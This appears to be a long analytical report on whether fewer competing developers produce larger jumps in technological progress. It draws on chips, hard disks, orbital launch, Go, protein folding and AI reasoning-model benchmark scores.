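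A combined score reflects what the manufacturers were competing on better than any single parameter does, but it is still an imperfect measure. In a preliminary check, Bonaccorsi and colleagues found no clear relation between an engine's efficiency score and the number sold. Some airlines cared more about one quality than about overall efficiency.

The choice of measure can also create a jump where customers would have noticed little change. AI Impacts recorded its largest telegraph jump for a 140-character message. The first cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

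### How the cases were chosen

AI Impacts looked for jumps in technological progress by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. This produced about ninety suggestions, of which around fifty remain unexamined or unfinished. From the rest, researchers picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

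This kind of selection would hide much of the effect of competition, even if the effect were large. Suppose 40% of neglected measures contain a jump, but only 10% of crowded ones do. If researchers include every trend with a jump and one in ten of those without, 87% of the neglected measures in their sample and 53% of the crowded ones will contain a jump, so a fourfold difference will shrink to less than twofold.

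Comparing odds instead of percentages avoids this problem. Medical researchers often do this when they recruit people because they have a disease and compare them with healthy people. In the example, the odds of a jump are six times higher for neglected measures than for crowded ones, both in the world and in the biased sample. So someone could still test the claim with AI Impacts' cases by adding the number of developers to each, if selection depended only on whether a trend contained a jump.

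Whether a technology was included probably also depended on how much people cared about it. People suggest famous inventions, and good records survive mainly for things that somebody thought worth recording. AI Impacts also left out measures very far from anyone's concern, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because it expected them to jump for uninteresting reasons. This was reasonable for its purposes, but it removed the most neglected measures, which should have the most jumps if the claim is true.

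Measuring jumps in years creates a bias in the other direction. If crowded fields progress faster, the same improvement equals fewer years of progress there, so they will seem smoother even if their steps are just as large. A fair test would also have to compare step sizes in percentage terms.

Later work doesn't avoid these problems. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* provides a partial independent check, including on ship sizes and the time it takes to travel around the world, but it also set out to find technologies that might have caused jumps. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* is a more recent study of historical inventions. A commenter objected that it drew heavily on AI Impacts' cases and so left out important technologies that had developed gradually.

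A better dataset would start with a random sample of measures, as Grace also suggests. For each year, it would record the number of independent developers and their total spending separately.

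## Industries that shrank to a few firms

A few industries have nearly complete data on both the number of competitors and technological progress, because trade publications counted the firms while engineers recorded performance. The number of firms making the most advanced chips fell from many to three within about two decades, as did the number making hard disks. In orbital launch, a few protected suppliers were the only competitors until a newcomer entered. These industries are the closest precedents for a shrinking set of AI labs.

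### Leading-edge chips

Chip manufacturing improves in generations called process nodes. Each new node traditionally shortened the smallest feature on a chip by about 30%, so a transistor took up roughly half its former area (0.7 × 0.7). While this lasted, the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year. Memory chips improved even more regularly. From the mid-1970s, according to the economist Kenneth Flamm, a new generation arrived every three years and stored four times as many bits as the one before, equivalent to doubling every 18 months.

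The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* counts 25 manufacturers of leading-edge chips in 2002 and four by about 2019. It attributes the decline to the cost of a leading-edge factory, which had risen by 11% a year for 25 years, or about fourteenfold. GlobalFoundries stopped competing at the leading edge in 2018, when it canceled its 7-nanometer program, according to Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies able to make processors below 10 nanometers at commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023).

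The gains in chip density from one process to the next did not get bigger as firms dropped out. TSMC reports that its 5-nanometer process of 2020 was about 1.8 times as dense as the previous one, its 3-nanometer process of late 2022 about 1.7 times, and its 2-nanometer process of late 2025 only about 1.15 times, though the last figure is for a whole chip and the others are for logic circuits alone. If density had kept doubling every two years, those gains would have taken about 1.7, 1.5 and 0.4 years. They took roughly two, two and a half and three years, so each fell short of the old trend.

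The decline in costs may have slowed even more. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) reports that computing costs fell so dependably that people in almost every field came to plan on it, but that the end of this decline appears to be in sight. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM reports a claim that the cost per transistor stopped falling somewhere below 22 or 14 nanometers. The slowdown and the lack of competitors probably have the same cause, so the first shouldn't be blamed on the second. As transistors approach physical limits, each further step costs more, and fewer companies can pay for it.

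Intel's trouble with its 10-nanometer process shows one thing a second developer is good for. Intel tried to raise density 2.7-fold in a single step, ran years late, and reached volume production only in 2019, five years after its previous process. If Intel had been alone, the record for the whole field would have been flat for five years and then risen suddenly. But TSMC and Samsung kept releasing new processes in the meantime, so the field's record shows very little of this. (The sudden rise would still have been below trend, since a 2.7-fold gain is worth less than three years at a two-year doubling.)

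### Hard disks

About a dozen companies made hard disks in 1996. By 2012 there were three: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) covers this consolidation from 1996 to 2016. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 3,333 for three equal firms. Igami and Uetake's slides on the same work give values of 806 for 1985, 2,459 for 2011 and 3,832 for 2013.

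Storage got much cheaper over the same period. In the data for a 2016 draft by Igami and Uetake, the average price of a gigabyte ranges from about $179 to about three cents. If the highest price came at the start and the lowest at the end, the price fell by a little over a third per year on average.

Progress in storage density slowed, as it did in chips. Density roughly doubled every year in the late 1990s, when there were still many firms, but by the 2010s it was growing by about 10 to 20% a year. The biggest innovation of the three-firm era has been Seagate's heat-assisted recording, which briefly heats the disk while writing to it. It reached volume sales in 2024, after more than a decade of promises, and raised the capacity of each disk by about a third. That gain equals about two years of progress at 15% a year, far less than a ten-year jump.

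Igami and Uetake wanted to know how far regulators should let such an industry shrink. They couldn't rerun history with different mergers, so they built a model of the industry. They estimated how demand responds to price and inferred each firm's costs from its market share, reasoning that a firm that sells more must be able to produce more cheaply. In each month of the model, at most one firm can make a major decision. It can leave the industry, invest in productivity, offer to buy a rival, or do nothing. They inferred the cost of each option from the decisions firms actually made. If firms often merged for small gains, for example, merging must have cost them little.

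In the 2016 draft, a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. Beyond three, it keeps rising slowly for the most productive firms, stays flat for average ones, and often falls for the weakest. Igami and Uetake call this shape a plateau. Their later slides simulate what would have happened if regulators had blocked mergers at different points:

| Mergers blocked | Average number of firms | Total innovations |
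|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 45.5 |
| With two firms left | 6.12 | 47.8 |
| With three or fewer left | 6.24 | 48.8 |
| With six or fewer left | 6.46 | 50.5 |

Allowing every merger reduces innovations by about 7% compared with the usual rule of stopping mergers at three firms, and a much stricter rule increases them by about 3%. The draft had recommended stopping at five firms, but Igami later summarized the work as showing that the usual rule was about right.

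These results are less informative about smoothness than they look. The model assumes that storage density would have grown in the same way with any number of firms. An innovation in the model is a firm upgrading its equipment, which always raises productivity by exactly one step, so the steps could never have become larger. The draft also has little data to estimate from, with 25 innovations and six mergers.

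*Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) examines the effects of the 2011 and 2012 mergers that reduced the hard disk industry from five firms to three. It uses makers of flash memory, a rival storage technology, to estimate what would have happened without the mergers. R&D spending rose relative to revenue at Seagate and Western Digital. Patents fell, which the paper attributes mostly to less duplication and less defensive patenting. Seagate and Toshiba brought out more new models, while Western Digital brought out fewer.

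China's competition authority made Western Digital run the business it had bought from Hitachi separately for two years, including the research. During that time the industry had three firms but arguably four independent research programs, which makes it hard to say how many developers to count. Seagate faced milder conditions and got more out of its research, which suggests that keeping programs apart is not always better.

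Rapid technological progress may itself reduce the number of firms in an industry, so a fall in that number is not necessarily the cause of any later change in the pace of progress. In *Creative Destruction in Industries*, Jovanovic and Tse (2007) plotted data for eight products, including televisions, penicillin and zips, and found that the faster the price had been falling, the sooner a large share of the producers left. They argue that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete, and some firms quit rather than replace it.

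### Would Intel have done better alone?

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) provides the best direct evidence on the size of technological advances in a concentrated field. From 1993 to 2004, Intel and its only serious rival, AMD, sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. Performance doubled roughly every seven quarters, but unevenly. The best chip didn't improve in more than a fifth of quarters, and it improved by over 20% in nearly a fifth.

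Progress was very smooth on the scale that AI Impacts uses for jumps. A 20% gain equals less than six months of progress at that pace. A ten-year jump would have required a processor nearly 60 times as fast as the best one of the previous quarter. So two developers were enough for smooth progress in this field, at least over those twelve years.

Goettler and Gordon mainly wanted to know how competition affected the speed of innovation. They estimated how much buyers cared about quality and price, and how well each company turned investment into faster chips. They then solved the model again without AMD and found that the quality of Intel's chips would have improved 4.2% faster. Processors don't wear out, so a monopolist has to compete with the chips it has already sold, and it can charge enough for better ones to make developing them worthwhile. Consumers would still have lost about $12 billion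 a year, because prices would have been 50% higher.

The finding depends on the industry. In the same model, competition speeds up innovation when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, when enough of them are buying for the first time, or when firms can copy some, but not too much, of each other's work. Goettler and Gordon compared the duopoly with a world in which AMD had never existed, so their estimate doesn't describe a merger.

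In the model, total investment also rises when the number of developers falls. Intel alone invests about $1.67 billion a quarter, twice the $830 million that the two companies invest together, but it produces only 4.2% more innovation. Each innovation is a step of fixed size, and the average wait for one falls from about 5 months to 4.8. Losing a competitor would therefore make hardly any difference to the performance record in this model.

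### The inverted U

Most economists who study how competition affects innovation have compared many industries at once. The best-known result is in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They followed 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994 and counted their US patents, giving more weight to those cited often by later patents. They measured competition by profit margins, reasoning that firms facing strong competition can't charge much more than their costs. Innovation was highest when competition was moderate and lower when it was weaker or stronger, so the graph looks like an upside-down U.

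In Aghion and colleagues' explanation, more competition makes evenly matched rivals try harder to get ahead, because it lowers their profits while they remain level. When one firm is far behind, more competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it tries less. As competition increases, more industries end up with one firm clearly ahead, and the second effect outweighs the first. Since successful innovation also changes profit margins, Aghion and colleagues used privatizations and other policy changes to isolate the effect of competition.

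The curve has not held up well in later studies. Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American companies and found a mildly negative relationship, with no peak. Juan Correa (2012) reanalyzed the British data and found that more competition went with more innovation until the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a specialized patent court, but that there was no clear relationship afterwards. Bennato and colleagues point out that even if the curve is real, it gives little guidance about a particular industry unless somebody knows the level of competition at which innovation starts to fall.

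Profit margins don't reliably indicate how many developers are competing, because two companies in a price war may earn lower margins than ten that each serve a separate part of the market. The studies by Aghion, by Goettler and Gordon, and by Igami and Uetake all measure how much innovation happens, not how smoothly it happens. A field can produce the same amount in many small steps or a few large ones.

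Still, the rates allow a rough estimate of the backlog. In the simple backlog model, with the finding rate still at 0.1 a year, going from ten searchers to five raises the backlog from one year of progress to two, so the field ends up a year further behind than it would have been. A much stronger newcomer could later make up that year of progress all at once.

In the disk simulations, losing 7% of innovations over twenty or thirty years amounts to losing about one and a half to two years of innovation. Even if every lost improvement stayed available, a newcomer could add only about that much to a jump. The model assumes that density would have grown anyway, so the estimate covers only the progress that the modeled firms control. Goettler and Gordon's result for processors implies no loss.

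### Orbital launch

In December 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which launched nearly all large American military satellites, merged their rocket businesses into United Launch Alliance. The government paid the new company to keep its rockets available, on top of paying for launches. The company had almost no competition for launching these satellites until 2015, when the US Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9. Europe, Russia, China, India and Japan also kept their own launchers, largely to avoid depending on other countries' rockets.

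Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, collected launch prices in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018). From 1970 to 2000, the average price of putting a kilogram into low orbit stayed at around $18,500, with no clear downward trend. The advertised price of the Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010, works out to $2,720 per kilogram. The jump in years of earlier progress is hard to calculate here, because the formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, which was close to zero. If the price had been falling by 1% a year, a drop of this size would have taken about 190 years.

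That comparison overstates SpaceX's improvement. The $2,720 figure is the price of a launch that recovers the booster divided by the payload of a launch that discards it, and a fairer figure is probably closer to $4,000. The average also includes some very expensive rockets. Futron, a consultancy, put the price of Russia's Proton in 2000 at about $4,300 a kilogram, or a little over $6,000 in 2018 money. The Falcon 9 was perhaps a third to a half cheaper than the cheapest rockets on the world market. The huge price drop was in the American market, so the disagreement about where a field ends matters as much here as it did for the Wright brothers.

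Much of SpaceX's cost reduction seems to have been available for years to any supplier with a strong enough reason to pursue it. In 2011 NASA estimated that developing the Falcon 9 by the agency's traditional methods would have cost nearly $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million. The early Falcon 9 burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, as rockets had done since the 1950s. SpaceX later landed the rocket upright, which a small American test vehicle called the DC-X had done in 1993.

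### What kept chips and disks smooth

The number of developers is a poor predictor of which of these industries progressed smoothly. When SpaceX entered the market, at least half a dozen organizations around the world were launching satellites, twice as many as now make leading-edge chips, yet launch progressed less smoothly than chipmaking. Most of those launch companies had no customer who would leave if the price didn't fall.

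Computer manufacturers kept two or more suppliers for each important part, and could easily switch between disk makers because the drives were interchangeable. A former industry executive told Igami and Uetake that "nobody cared who makes their disk drives" so long as they were cheap and of reasonable quality. ICLE, a think tank that argues against antitrust action in the chip industry, says a manufacturer that is late with a single generation can lose customers for years. Military customers, by contrast, had good reason to pay extra for a rocket with a long record of success, because a satellite can cost several times as much as its launch.

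Chipmakers also share suppliers. The Dutch company ASML sells about 75% of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways*. When ASML builds a better machine, all three leading manufacturers can buy it, and none of them gets far ahead for long. A count of chipmakers leaves out these suppliers, who do much of the search for improvements. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry also published a roadmap of what suppliers would have to deliver and when. Progress came in regular steps because the industry had agreed on them, which has little to do with rivals taking easy gains. The roadmap also led everyone to work on the same improvements, so one that wasn't on it could have gone unnoticed for a long time.

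The threat of entry is a less likely explanation for smooth progress. Igami and Uetake say that entry into the hard disk industry had almost stopped by 1996, and progress stayed smooth for the next twenty years. New firms had mattered more before then. Research cited by Jovanovic and Tse found that start-ups founded by people from existing firms pioneered all five new drive sizes in its data. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) examined why established disk makers were slower than entrants. One explanation he tested, similar to Arrow's, is that a new product takes sales from the firm's old one.

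The disk industry's most dangerous competitor was flash memory, which came from outside the industry. Flash drives find data in microseconds, while hard disks take several milliseconds, so storage suddenly became much faster when flash drives arrived. Flash cost more per gigabyte, however, so there was no similar jump in affordability. The three disk makers had improved density and price smoothly, but this did not protect them from a sudden gain in speed that they had never been able to offer.

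Entry by new firms matters most as a way to find out whether existing firms have left a backlog of possible improvements. Before SpaceX, thirty years of flat launch prices could have meant that rockets were hard to improve. The slowdown in chips and disks may likewise reflect physical limits, or the remaining firms may be overlooking improvements, and their records aren't enough to determine which. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* lists Rapidus, a new Japanese company, among those investing in advanced production. If Rapidus or another newcomer overtook TSMC on a much smaller budget, that would be strong evidence that three firms had been leaving large gains untaken.

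## Jumps in Go, protein folding and language models

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has twice entered a field as a newcomer and so tested whether the existing developers had missed large gains. The first field was computer Go, where a few individuals were writing the best programs on small budgets. The second was protein folding, where about a hundred groups were competing, most of them small and academic. Language models differ from both because many companies were already spending billions of dollars on them when their largest recent jump came. Comparing the three fields helps separate the effect of the number of competitors from the effect of their funding, though three cases can't settle much.

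### Go

Before 2015 the strongest Go programs were Crazy Stone, by the French researcher Rémi Coulom, and Zen, which Christiano described in Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange as mostly the work of one programmer. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind rated these programs and their own on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score:

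expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A player 230 points stronger should win 79% of games, which is roughly the advantage of one amateur rank, or dan. The ratings were:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Pachi | 1,298 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 |

The larger version of AlphaGo was therefore about five ranks, or dan, ahead of Crazy Stone. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the human champion in about a decade. At that pace, AlphaGo's lead equaled about five years of progress. Subtracting a year or two for the time since the previous record leaves a jump of three or four years. This agrees with Christiano's estimate of "a few years" and is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

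Christiano attributed the jump to a large lab taking over from individual programmers, and the resources behind AlphaGo support his explanation. Twenty people wrote the AlphaGo paper. DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's networks on 50 graphics processors for three weeks, and the larger version used 176 to play. With a single graphics processor and two seconds a move, AlphaGo had a rating of only about 2,180, roughly one rank above Crazy Stone. A hobbyist with the trained networks and that hardware would have seen about a year of progress.

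He also claimed, more precisely, that a graph of Elo against research spending would show nothing unusual. He admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail and was closer to predicting this than explaining it. The claim remains untested because there is no record of what people spent on Go programs. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little that was new to AI as a whole. They can both be right, because the methods existed elsewhere but nobody had paid to bring them to Go, so unused improvements accumulated.

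Careful observers had some warning. In December 2014 two teams, one at the University of Edinburgh and one that included DeepMind researchers, published neural networks that predicted experts' moves. The second team's network beat GNU Go, an older free program, in 97% of games without looking ahead. AlphaGo beat a professional, Fan Hui, ten months later. Facebook was working on a similar but much weaker program at the time.

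Chess is a useful comparison because DeepMind later applied one method, AlphaZero, to both chess and Go. People had worked on chess engines for decades, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists them among Christiano's favorite examples of gradual progress. In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine maintained by volunteers. It won 28 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that chess programs had improved by around 50 points a year over the long run, so the lead equaled about two years of progress.

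The jump was smaller in chess, which had the longer history of effort, as the backlog model predicts. However, strong chess players draw most of their games, which compresses the ratings, and critics thought DeepMind had given Stockfish poor settings. Stockfish's contributors also had far less money than DeepMind, so accumulated effort seems to have mattered more than annual budget.

AlphaGo kept improving after its first win against a professional. DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 at 3,739 and the one that beat top professionals online around the new year of 2017 at 4,858. Converting these ratings to ranks is doubtful, but if a rank is still worth 230 points, the later version was nearly 13 ranks above Crazy Stone, which would make the total improvement close to a ten-year jump. Yudkowsky wondered whether Elo still measures the same thing far above human level,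 when only a few AIs are playing one another, and Christiano agreed that it becomes "extremely problematic".

DeepMind's spending also left easy gains for others to find. In 2019 David Wu published KataGo, a Go program that surpassed Facebook's best one, ELF OpenGo, after training with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Large budgets had made Go programs much stronger, but the programs were still very inefficient, and one programmer with a modest cluster found many of the remaining improvements.

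### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the sequence had occupied biologists for half a century. Every two years they test their methods in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organizers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. They then score each prediction from 0 to 100:

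score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, P₂ is the percentage within two, and so on.

Ninety-eight groups entered CASP13 in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaFold gave the most accurate prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, while the runner-up did so for three. Around a hundred groups took part in CASP14 in 2020, and DeepMind's redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, won by a much larger margin. On the hardest proteins, the winner's median score was about 40 in 2016, nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. Predictions that score above about 90 are roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

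Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist working on the same problem, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13: "What just happened?"* (2018) that the first AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one, a jump of about two years. If its gain of nearly 20 points was twice the usual rate, AlphaFold 2's further gain of more than 25 points equaled over five years of progress at the usual rate, a jump of another three or four years. These estimates use a period of fast progress as the baseline. Both jumps would be far larger compared with the roughly ten earlier years of near-stagnation that AlQuraishi also described.

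The jumps in protein folding were about as large as the one in Go, even though the field had many more competitors. AlQuraishi wrote that only a handful of researchers had worked on Go, whereas dozens of academic groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers had worked on protein structure, many of them for decades. He added that a DeepMind team of about ten had beaten them all.

His explanation was mainly about how academic science is organized. Rival groups are small and exchange their methods slowly, sometimes only at the next contest, while DeepMind's researchers worked on one system together and could share results the same day. In the simple backlog model, the whole field has an improvement as soon as anyone finds it. If an improvement instead takes two years to spread, a hundred groups can each hold a useful piece while no group has all the pieces. The divided yeast populations adapted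 slowly for much the same reason.

AlQuraishi was harsher about the drug companies. They had far more money than the academics and far more to gain from solving the problem than Google did, yet they let an outsider overtake them. His complaint makes it hard to say how well funded the field was, because people who cared about proteins had a great deal of money but very little of it went to predicting their structure.

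Computing power alone doesn't explain the result. DeepMind said the hardware that trained AlphaFold 2 was roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks, which a determined university could have rented. But DeepMind had also paid for many earlier experiments and a large team. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, 19 of whom contributed equally. If building the system required that many people working closely together, a hundred more four-person groups would have made little difference.

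Yudkowsky gave AlphaFold 2 as an example of sudden progress. He said each of its parts probably had a precedent somewhere in AI, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He also thought that AlphaFold 2 had crossed a threshold because, unlike its predecessor, it was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's structure.

Christiano replied that he didn't know how many people had been working on the problem or what AlphaFold 2 was good for, and guessed that its value was small. He would be surprised by research that produced something worth vastly more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return in a case someone had picked because it went well. His guess looks wrong about AlphaFold's scientific value, since its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But he was mostly talking about money, and his test is harder to apply to AlphaFold's financial value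 because DeepMind gave most of the predictions away.

Academic groups caught up quickly once they knew what was possible. About a year after CASP13, a method from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and its collaborators was outperforming the first AlphaFold on the same proteins. In the summer of 2021, less than eight months after DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, the laboratory released RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. The academics could evidently do this kind of work, but we can't infer from their speed in copying it how soon they would have found it themselves.

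### Reasoning models

Language models had many developers and a lot of money by 2024, so if the claim about competition is right, their capabilities should improve in smaller jumps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

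On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely available reasoning models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach them to work through a problem at length before answering. They scored 135.9 and 136.6 on the index. The full version, o1, followed on 17 December with 142.7. The September and December releases each raised the record by more than six points, the two largest increases between GPT-4's release and June 2026. No later record in that period beat the previous one by more than about three and a half points.

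How many years of progress they represent depends on the earlier rate. The record rose by only 3.3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI puts the longer-run pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. At 15 points a year, the September gain is worth about five months of progress, and at 3.3 it is worth two years. Subtracting the time that passed between records gives these jumps:

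| Assumed rate | September 2024 | September and December 2024 together |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year | 21 months | 3 years 5 months |
| 8 points a year | 7 months | 13 months |
| 15 points a year | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The fastest rate makes the steps look too ordinary because it comes partly from the steps themselves. The slowest makes them look too exceptional because it starts at GPT-4, which The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls an outlier at launch. Eight points a year is probably the fairest choice, although Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. At that rate, the jump to reasoning models equalled about a year of progress.

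Revisions to the index affect the size of the jump almost as much as the choice of rate does. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's table, the May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 points, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The September step was then only 4.1 points, a jump of about five months at the pace from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, instead of 21. In the later table, that version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scores only 127.1. Even there, the uncertainty ranges of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini overlap.

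Release dates also affect the result, as Christiano expected. OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, three days after o1 became available to developers, but released it only the following April. It scored 147.1. If the index counted announcements, the record would have risen by 17 points in six months instead of 13. (The system OpenAI demonstrated in December wasn't identical to the one it later sold.)

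The reasoning models' jump of about a year is smaller than the jumps in Go and protein folding, so the three fields fall in the order that the argument about money predicts. That order is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the slowest of the three rates the reasoning models' jump is about as large as AlphaGo's. The jump also happened at the state of the art, where Christiano had not expected jumps.

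The improvement seems to have taken little computation compared with what companies were already using. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025. In Epoch's table, R1 scored 6.7 points more than the original V3, yet its total training computation was only about 6% larger. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out a month later without this kind of training, took roughly a hundred times as much computation to train as R1 and scored two points less. Reasoning models use more computation each time they answer, so part of the cost shifted from the developer to the user.

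Whether this was a backlog depends on when the improvement became possible. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and developers may have gone two years without using reinforcement learning to build on this, even though many of them were competing. Or reinforcement learning may have worked well only once the underlying models were good enough, in which case OpenAI made the improvement almost as soon as it was possible.

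Progress stayed faster afterwards, whereas it would have returned to its old speed if reasoning models had only cleared a backlog. From o1 in December 2024 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the record rose by almost 14 points a year, well above either estimate of the earlier pace. Some of the jumps AI Impacts recorded came with a similar lasting change in speed. Larger budgets may also have contributed, and Epoch says only that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

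Rivals matched the method within months. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and the version it published in January scored 136.3, level with OpenAI's September models. DeepSeek-R1 passed those models 130 days after their release, scoring 139.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then beat the full o1 on 25 March 2025, 98 days after o1's release, with a score of 144.9.

This speed is good evidence that a lead from one idea doesn't last long in a crowded field, but weaker evidence that competition makes the first step smaller. Some rivals may already have been close to the same discovery, in which case the gain would have come within months even without OpenAI. Others may have started seriously only because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Before September 2024 the leading developers were all investing heavily in larger models trained on more text, so the effective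 number of developers was probably lower than the number of companies.

The newest scores may be another departure from the trend. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the trend in reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5.5 Pro's April score of 161.3 gives an expected record of a little under 170 by the date of that report, which would put Fable 5.2 about three and a half months ahead of the trend.

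That calculation assumes that the April and November scores are on the same scale, which may not be true. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch changed the index's statistical method to get better estimates of uncertainty. The new scores depend on how Epoch treats perfect benchmark results, according to the title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so a perfect result would imply unlimited ability unless Epoch clips it, meaning that it counts the result as slightly less than 100%. The clipping value presumably matters most for the newest models, which have the most perfect or nearly perfect results.

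### Large ideas with gradual effects

Reasoning models were only one idea, so they can't show how much of AI's progress comes from large ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated this question. An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to the same performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had contributed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other papers that the remaining innovations added less than another factor of 10.

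Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing efficiency in one innovation, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its advantage over the previous design, the LSTM, grows with the amount of computation, so experiments on small models understate it. By extrapolating to large models, they could explain a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the transformer. The other innovation whose effect grew strongly with scale was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. At the scale of the largest models of 2025, the two innovations together accounted for about nine-tenths of the gains.

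Measured this way, algorithmic progress is very lumpy. Christiano compared new ideas in deep learning to modest increases in model size. This fits most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not the transformer, which mattered most. Yudkowsky had tentatively suggested transformers as an example of an insight that suddenly makes a technology work.

Yet the transformer caused no comparable jump when it appeared. Its inventors tested it on translation, where it beat the best previous English-to-German result by about two points on a scale of 100. When a method's advantage grows with computation, the gains appear only as fast as developers increase the computation they use. If, to use an invented figure, the advantage grew by 60% with each tenfold increase in computation, a millionfold increase would multiply it by about 17. That gain would be spread over ten years if developers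 took that long to increase computation a millionfold. A single large discovery can therefore produce fairly smooth progress, regardless of the number of developers.

The same arithmetic supports Christiano's exception for sudden spending. If computation increased a millionfold in one year, the whole gain would arrive in that year. If a developer discovered such a method today, when budgets are already enormous, most of its advantage would be available immediately. But the extrapolation from small experiments to the largest models is the weakest part of Gundlach and colleagues' argument, because they couldn't afford to train an LSTM at that scale for a direct comparison.

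### One benchmark or fifty

Scores on individual benchmarks rise much more sharply than the Capabilities Index. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments and makes it work out the rules. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's best verified score for a leading model was 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard test software the foundation uses for comparisons.

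Over the same six months, the record on the Capabilities Index rose from about 158 to Astra's 167. At the trend of 15 points a year, a nine-point gain would take roughly seven months, so the index was almost exactly on trend. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 can't be converted into years of progress because the benchmark was too new to have an earlier trend.

Smooth progress in general ability can produce a burst like this. Epoch AI relates each benchmark to the index with an S-shaped curve:

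score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is a model's position on the index, m is the position at which a model scores 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Going from a score of 5% to 95% takes about 5.9 ÷ k points on the index. For a steep benchmark with k at 0.6, this is about ten points, or eight months at 15 points a year. With k at 0.2, it is 29 points, or almost two years. Someone watching only the steep benchmark would see years of near-zero scores and then a sudden rise, even though the underlying ability improved at a constant rate.

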